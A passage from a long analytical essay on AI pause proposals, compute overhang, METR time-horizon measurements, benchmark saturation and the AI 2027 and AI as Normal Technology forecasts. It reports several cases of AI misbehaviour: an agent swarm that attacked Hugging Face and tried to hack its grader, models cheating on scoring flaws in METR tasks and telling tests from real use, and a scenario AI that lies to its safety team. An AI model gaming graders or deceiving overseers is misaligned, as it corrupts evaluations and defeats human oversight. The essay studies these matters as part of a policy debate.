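The most technical objection in that debate was that a pause would make later progress more sudden. If a government caps only the size of training runs, researchers keep finding better training methods with small models, and chip makers keep improving their chips, so a given budget would buy a larger run each year. The gap between the largest run developers are allowed to do and the largest they could do therefore widens for as long as the cap lasts. This gap is called the compute overhang ("compute" means computing power). If the cap then ends overnight, developers can go straight to the largest run they can afford, and the resulting model may be far stronger than any that people have tested.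 Without the cap, developers would have built the models in between and found some of the faults there.

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, wrote that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause, which would be a dangerous jump, but only about 15% during a six-month pause. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a long moratorium than against the pause that the signatories had requested. The rate is disputed. A commenter on *Against Argument from Overhang Risk* thought a three-year pause would leave developers with 64 times as much computing power per dollar, which implies a doubling every six months. Belrose's rate gives 2.3 times as much over three years.

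Cheaper chips alone would not cause a jump in AI capabilities. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a jump also requires that the cap ends suddenly or developers get round it, and that they can then catch up to where they would have been without it. Raising the cap a little each year, or requiring developers to pass an audit before each large training run, would make any jump much smaller.

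It is harder to say whether developers could catch up. Money alone would not be enough for a training run a thousand times larger, because engineers learn from each run how to do the next. A lab that has skipped two sizes will probably waste much of what it spends on the third. A pause would also interrupt the revenue, investment, hiring and faster research that new models bring, which makes a full catch-up less likely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that developers could once rent the computers they needed, but now have to build large data centres and wait for more chip factories. If data centres were not built during a pause, developers could not train on them afterwards, but they could use the many chips that had been running models for customers in the meantime.

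History offers little support for the fear of overhang, but the parallels with AI are poor. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found that overhang was uncommon in older technologies, though land speed records showed something like it for a time. A commenter proposed the naval treaties between the world wars, which held back the building of battleships while aircraft kept improving. By the commenter's weighting, America's carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. The author was not persuaded, because the tonnage figures were unreliable and the war itself explained the building. A reader of AI Impacts raised another objection, which seems stronger to me than any of these cases. The reader argued that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not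 anyone is training a frontier model.

Belrose and others also warned that a pause would let less careful developers take the lead. They argued that if only some Western countries took part, the least cautious researchers would move to countries outside the pause, illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and rival governments would invest to get ahead. The Future of Life Institute answered that rivals could not catch up in six months. For longer pauses, David Manheim pointed to treaties that had worked fairly well, such as the limits on nuclear arms and the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. None of those treaties restrained a product that companies expected to be the most profitable in history, so Belrose has the stronger argument unless the largest countries all join.

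The fear of a jump is in some tension with the fear of losing the lead. If a developer catches up quickly after a pause to where it would have been, there is a jump, but it loses no lasting ground to its rivals. There is no jump if it can only continue at its old rate, though it then loses ground. The result would probably be some of each, so a critic who assumes the worst on both counts is double-counting the delay.

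### Should the pause wait for better models?

Belrose also argued that a pause would limit research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Researchers improve a system by watching it misbehave and correcting it, and during a pause they could do this only with models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. She regarded the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they argued philosophy and ran toy experiments, and she thought much of what they concluded was misleading.

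Several readers disputed her optimism about GPT-4, pointing out that good behaviour in training does not show how a model will behave elsewhere, or that it has the goals it appears to have. Models now often distinguish a test from real use, which gives the sceptics' worry more weight than it had in 2023. But this also supports her main point, because nobody could have studied this behaviour in models too weak to have it.

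The natural conclusion is to pause later. In what Alexander calls the surgical pause, developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most advanced models to work with. The pause lasts slightly less than their lead over the nearest careless rival, so a leader that is two years ahead can spend almost two years on safety. Bostrom's later calculations, described above, support the same timing.

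The plan depends on how close the danger is and how long the lead is, and nobody may know either when deciding whether to pause. Its supporters advise caution on both, which in practice means stopping earlier and for a shorter time. The pause could also be hard to end. Matthew Barnett cited the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as an example of a temporary moratorium that became permanent. The overhang also grows for as long as a pause lasts.

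Manheim's alternative was to pause until governments had set up a regulator for frontier models, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. An advantage is that everyone can see when this condition has been met. It also changes the argument about timing, because a legislature doesn't need a more advanced model to set up an agency.

### Amodei's verdict on 2023

In his September 2026 essay calling for pacing, Amodei wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023. For him, the question had always been what anyone would do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and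 wrote that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger.

He is right about one kind of research, the study of how large groups of capable agents behave together. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the software that was grading it, and its members sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Researchers could not have learned about this kind of behavior from any amount of work with GPT-4.

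Other technical work was possible, though, and Amodei had helped to show it. In 2016 he was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Yudkowsky listed the next year among the papers showing that useful work need not wait. One of its problems was how to stop a system from gaming the measure used to reward it, and an attack on the grader is an extreme case of that. Belrose's own list of recent progress in alignment included Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. Anthropic developed it with models of the GPT-4 generation or weaker. Engineers could also have spent 2023 isolating test computers from the internet and protecting model weights from theft, which is mostly ordinary computer security.

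The legal work needed stronger models even less. The 2023 signatories had asked for a regulator, a register of large computing facilities, an auditing profession, liability rules, and public money for safety research. The first step in Amodei's own 2026 plan is to place outside evaluators inside each company with the access of an employee, an idea he takes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside staff. That precedent already existed in 2023. His second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and he notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Those forms were no easier in 2023, and lawmakers could have started on an exemption then.

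The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, requires a way to verify that the other side is complying. Diplomats and engineers could have worked on that in 2023 with any chips and any data centre. Perhaps the best defence of Amodei's position is that it would have been harder to interest governments in the work then, because they had seen little to frighten them.

Still, nearly all of this could have gone ahead without stopping any training runs. At best, the pause itself would have moved the whole schedule back by six months. Legislators and diplomats would have had six more months to prepare before the agents of 2026 arrived, though they would have gained less if developers had caught up quickly after the pause. Researchers who needed to study those agents would have gained nothing, because they would have had no more time with them. Amodei's judgment is therefore sound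 if the purpose of a pause is to study models, but too harsh if it is also to prepare governments. He also has a stake in the question, since Anthropic was already building its own large models in 2023.

### "No fire alarm"

Saving the pause for the right moment requires enough people to recognise that moment together and act on it. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that this shared recognition will never come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

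Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate mainly from fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it sounds, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that there will be no equivalent alarm for advanced AI, only signs that somebody will always be able to explain away.

Yudkowsky uses historical examples to argue that even leading experts miss what is coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because they are striking, so they do not show how often experts get the timing right. He also described a panel of AI researchers who had agreed that human-level AI was far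 away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years, and after a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

The record since then mostly supports him. AI systems have passed tests that people once proposed as signs that human-level AI was near, such as chess, Go and making art, but this produced no general agreement that it was near. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes such milestones from warning shots, which are incidents such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning shot, but Amodei concedes that it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, which makes it the kind of ambiguous sign Yudkowsky had in mind.

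Yudkowsky expected heads of major AI laboratories to still be writing articles against worrying when the technology was almost complete. But by 2023 two of them had signed a warning about extinction, and in 2026 Amodei and Pachocki asked for limits on their own industry. Researchers no longer risk much embarrassment by saying that AI is dangerous. People still dispute how near the danger is and what to do about it, so the fear of embarrassment that he inferred from the smoke experiment may explain less of the delay than he supposed. Companies with billions of dollars at stake have other reasons not to act on the danger.

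He also defined an alarm very strictly, as an unmistakable sign that everyone knows and agrees on. A delay in frontier training needs only a few companies and governments to agree, and they could do so while most of the world was still arguing.

One reader of the essay noted that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drilled them to as children. By that reasoning, developers and governments could agree now to stop when a model reaches a somewhat arbitrary test result, whether or not everyone is frightened by then. Pachocki's common thresholds, which are still unspecified, are an attempt at such an alarm.

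## METR's time horizons and the tests that AI outgrew

Developers can agree to stop at a particular test result only if the test still works when models reach that result, and several well-known tests have not lasted that long. The most cited measure in debates about how far along AI is comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Three years later an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR had almost no tasks hard enough to measure how far beyond that its horizon extended.

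### How METR measures a time horizon

METR needs tasks of very different lengths that a computer can mark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four file names belongs to a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

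METR paid professionals to do most of these tasks and timed them. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow worker than an ordinary average is. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

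Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. METR counted every run as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

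Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. The curve fits these results exactly if h is one hour and β is 1. For any other success rate p, the horizon is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so this model's 80% horizon is a quarter of an hour. If β were 0.7, the 50% horizon would still be one hour, but the 80% horizon would drop to about eight minutes.

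An AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works alone for two hours, as people often assume. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

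Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. They found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which expanded the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows below come from it. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gave the longest horizon at the time as 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. Understanding AI reported the interval for that model. The last interval comes from The Decoder, as cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

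| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
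| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The January figures for recent models are somewhat too high because, until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty term that pulled the fitted curves away from the data. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. This correction is small compared with the rise in horizons since GPT-4, which is about two hundredfold.

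Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the trend. In January the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. On the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019, using the old estimates for the earliest models, and 89 days when measured from 2024.

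These rates give very different dates for reaching a time horizon of one working month. That is 167 hours, or about 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. The table shows how many months those doublings would take from the release of Opus 4.6, and how much the answer changes if the model's true horizon was at either end of its confidence interval.

| Doubling time | From 5 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
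|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | 15 months | 5 months |
| 207 days | 34 months | 26 months | 9 months |

Starting from a 12-hour time horizon, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in January 2027 at the fastest rate of growth and in April 2028 at the slowest. A legislature could pass a law by the later date but would have trouble doing so by the earlier one. Forecasts that build on METR's data, including the scenario AI 2027, also depend on the choice of growth rate.

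The 89-day figure probably overstates how fast the horizon grows among tasks that take hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. He found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rises steadily. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so the trend since 2024 starts in the range where difficulty hardly increases.

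### Why METR ran out of tasks

To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks the model can do and others it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so almost no tasks were left to set an upper limit on the estimate, and the top of its interval reached 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned that the figure was "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reported. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and by May 2026 METR's tracker carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

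The human times are also thin at the top. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Fox notes that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate, and it is easy to see why. In the original study, people succeeded in only about half of their attempts on the longer sets of tasks. At that rate, three successful timings of a single month-long task would take six attempts and about 1,000 paid hours, or two fifths of all the human work in that study. (Log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text or code, needs no timed workers.)

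Another problem is that an AI may cheat, using a flaw in the scoring program to pass a task without doing the work. METR searches for suspicious runs and has several people review them. Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the horizon, counting it as a success raises it, and discarding it leaves fewer results, perhaps with the hardest tasks missing. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three incompatible values depending on how it scored cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust.

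Cheating on a test is evidence of a kind of ability, and perhaps a worrying one. But a single number can't show both how well a model programs and how readily it cheats, and the second may matter more in deciding whether to delay AI.

### A scale made of many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Because it includes harder benchmarks, it can still distinguish between models that have mastered the easier ones. The highest score rose from about 126 points for GPT-4 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

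Unlike an hour of work, a point on the index has no everyday meaning. But among the models METR measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At that rate, Epoch's estimate of 14 points of growth a year since late 2024 would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

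The agreement with METR's faster trends is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the conversion from points to horizons uses METR's own measurements and both scales rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures, including its index, clearly sped up in 2024, about when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because reinforcement learning suits programming and mathematics so well.

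### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch built FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to stay difficult for a long time. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the test saturated.

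Those two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. The corrections could not account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they show how hard it is to write a test near the limit of what experts can check. If an answer key contains many mistakes, even a perfect model gets a mediocre score, and people may conclude that AI has reached a plateau.

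ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. On 3 September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

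The model was the same, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, gives the model the state of the puzzle and manages what it can remember from earlier moves. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which it uses for every company's models, and ARC Prize treats that score as the one to compare. The higher score came from a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence.

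The standard harness is fairer for ranking companies, but the higher score is more relevant to whether a system has become dangerous, because customers and attackers will use whatever software works best. A pause set to begin at 90% would have started that day under one harness but not the other, so any agreement based on a test result has to specify the harness too.

### Only software?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart is based almost entirely on software and research tasks, and an AI that is good at programming may be poor at nursing or negotiation.

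METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on other benchmarks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so AI might manage a day's work in one occupation and a minute's work in another. The data for many of these benchmarks were less robust than the data for the software tasks.

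The objection is strong against using the chart to predict unemployment. It is weaker in the debate over delay, because much of the worry there is about cyberattacks and AI that helps build its successors, which are both mainly software work.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and most jobs are not like that. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that the time horizon overstates what models can do in real work, though its growth rate may still be about right. But even the messiest tasks in the set are much tidier than an ordinary job, so the same may not hold for messier work.

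The human times also depend on who does the work. When METR tried the method on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers did. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A one-hour horizon on METR's scale therefore corresponds to roughly 3 to 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the code well.

That helps explain a result that seems to contradict the chart. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 jobs that needed doing, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. With AI, the work took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their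 time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The jobs took about two hours on average, and the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. If the 5-to-18-fold gap also applied to their projects, a model with a one-hour horizon could reliably help with only small pieces of such a job. The programmers lost time writing instructions, waiting, and checking or repairing the results. The trial is good evidence about skilled programmers working in familiar code with the tools of early 2025, but it offers little evidence about beginners or about later models with horizons of many hours.

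METR started a second trial in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers refused to join rather than work without AI, and others withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. Both problems would tend to hide the largest gains, and METR thought it likely that AI was helping more in early 2026 than a year earlier. As AI becomes normal in a profession, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it for comparison.

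### The gap inside OpenAI and Google

Companies have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at the companies' own work, which avoids the problem of artificial tasks. From such figures, Naam calculated that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. The 80% horizons predicted from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the charts mislead about present capabilities and how fast they are growing. He says insiders' knowledge of their own code could account for a tenfold gap, which leaves a factor of three or four to explain.

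Naam is persuasive about the level, but his conclusion about growth depends on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve can be fitted to each pair of figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths:

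| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At the 50% level, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend, but at 80% it hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks but apparently still failed at many short ones. A curve fitted to two points is a rough guide, especially when it is extrapolated from hours down to minutes. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Still, Naam and METR may both be right about growth, because they describe different parts of the curve.

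### Is half the time good enough?

METR chose a 50% success rate partly because it is the easiest point to measure, although employers would expect a worker to succeed far more often. Estimating a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. OpenAI's figures cast some doubt on this, because in them the 80% horizon fell further behind.

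Different decisions call for different success rates. A hospital considering an AI system for prescriptions needs to know its time horizon at a success rate of 99% or higher, which may still be very short. A criminal trying to break into a company may need only one success in ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 65%. Attempts are not fully independent, as GPT-5's record shows, because a model may fail at the same task every time. The same model can therefore be too unreliable to deploy and still capable enough to be dangerous, and people who quote only one success rate will miss one of these problems.

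### Longer tasks and poorer judgment

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks than the old set, with estimates of how long they take humans, and open-ended work relevant to automating AI research.

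Some AI abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed an account in MIT Technology Review. But AI models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

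These results fit Epoch's warning about checkable answers. Developers can reward a model for code that runs, but rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The same difficulty slows testing, since METR's staff had to judge the proposed tests themselves and would have to do so again for every new model.

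## Two forecasts from the same evidence: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two groups of researchers who had seen the same models and test scores published forecasts of AI within two weeks of each other. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI surpasses people at every task during 2027, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the effects on the economy will take decades. The forecasts differ mostly on what limits the pace. *AI 2027* argues that it is research, which AI can speed up, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that it is everything that has to happen after the research, much of which AI can't speed up.

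### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and in 2021 he wrote a forecast that correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary progress in training methods that the company makes in one week with AI's help. Better methods account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest. So if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of m makes overall progress (1 + m)/2 times as fast. The last column below uses this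 formula.

| Date in the story | Model | Progress multiplier | Overall speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| By January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |

Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. But research goes only four times as fast, because experiments take time and computing power and Agent-3 lacks "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

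If coding takes up a share s of research time and AI makes it instantaneous, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s). That fourfold gain would therefore require coding to take up 75% of research time. If coding took up half, making it instantaneous would only double the pace. The forecasters used more detailed estimates, but they had to make a similar judgment about how much of research is coding.

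In the story, OpenBrain then has Agent-3 build training exercises for the skills it lacks. A model uses a lot of computing power to work out a good answer, its successor learns to give that answer at once, and the company repeats the process. This already works in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that by 2027 models will also judge more subjective work well enough for this training. Models designed useless tests for METR, which suggests that this step may be harder than it is in the story.

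The timing in AI 2027 also depends on the growth of METR's time horizons continuing to accelerate. In early 2025, the best models had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working year would take 13 doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, AI would get there in the summer of 2029, two years later than in the scenario.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* makes the forecast sound more certain than Kokotajlo and colleagues were. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) reading it as an 80th-percentile fast case. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that so much detail makes any story less likely to come true but gives people specific claims to dispute, which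 is a fair defence.

### Why the effects might take decades

The other forecast is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as slowly as other powerful technologies have, and they expect people to control it as they have controlled those technologies. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

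"AI as Normal Technology" separates four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used software as an example. The language model leads to an AI code editor, individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people may have individually tailored software.

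Safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most used simple statistical methods that are decades old.

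Organisations are slow to adopt AI even where safety matters less. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of that time, it raises labour productivity by less than 1%.

A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but many will not use it. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has made AI spread slightly faster than older technologies, but that the spread feels much faster because people have to decide immediately whether to use each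 new feature.

Alexander thinks the main dispute is over recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it, because they think an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. For example, a hospital needs evidence from its own patients however capable the software is. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

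That footnote concedes a lot. The obstacles they describe slow down hospitals and law firms, but in *AI 2027* the technology has to spread through only one company, where the staff are keen and the product is software. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers from early 2025, makes a similar point: AI could speed up science without widespread adoption, and perhaps without perfect reliability. (The same primer cites a study in which AI helped scientists discover 44% more materials. MIT later said that it had no confidence in that study's data.)

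### What each forecast implies for delay

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast, not a recommendation, but their story makes some kinds of delay look much more useful than others. The fictional company OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public while using it for research, so a ban on releases would change little. The company needs more time to study its models, because as Agent-3's training goes on, its lies become rarer and the safety team can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company shuts down its most advanced model and goes back to one whose reasoning people can read.

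The preferred plan in AI 2040, a sequel to AI 2027, is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* compares the plan to the pause that people called for in early 2023 and argues that its economics are absurd. In the scenario, the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%.

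Narayanan and Kapoor see much less reason to slow the development of AI. They say benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so governments should focus on deployment and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

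In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts companies rather than the people who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the case for it must be. They also doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI out of circulation. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rival states can match the best models within months.

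Even so, they approve of a modest delay for testing before release. Done well, this testing could give defenders time to prepare for what a new model can do. Several people on the other side want something similar, but a few weeks of testing would not satisfy someone who fears that the danger starts inside the company, before a model is released.

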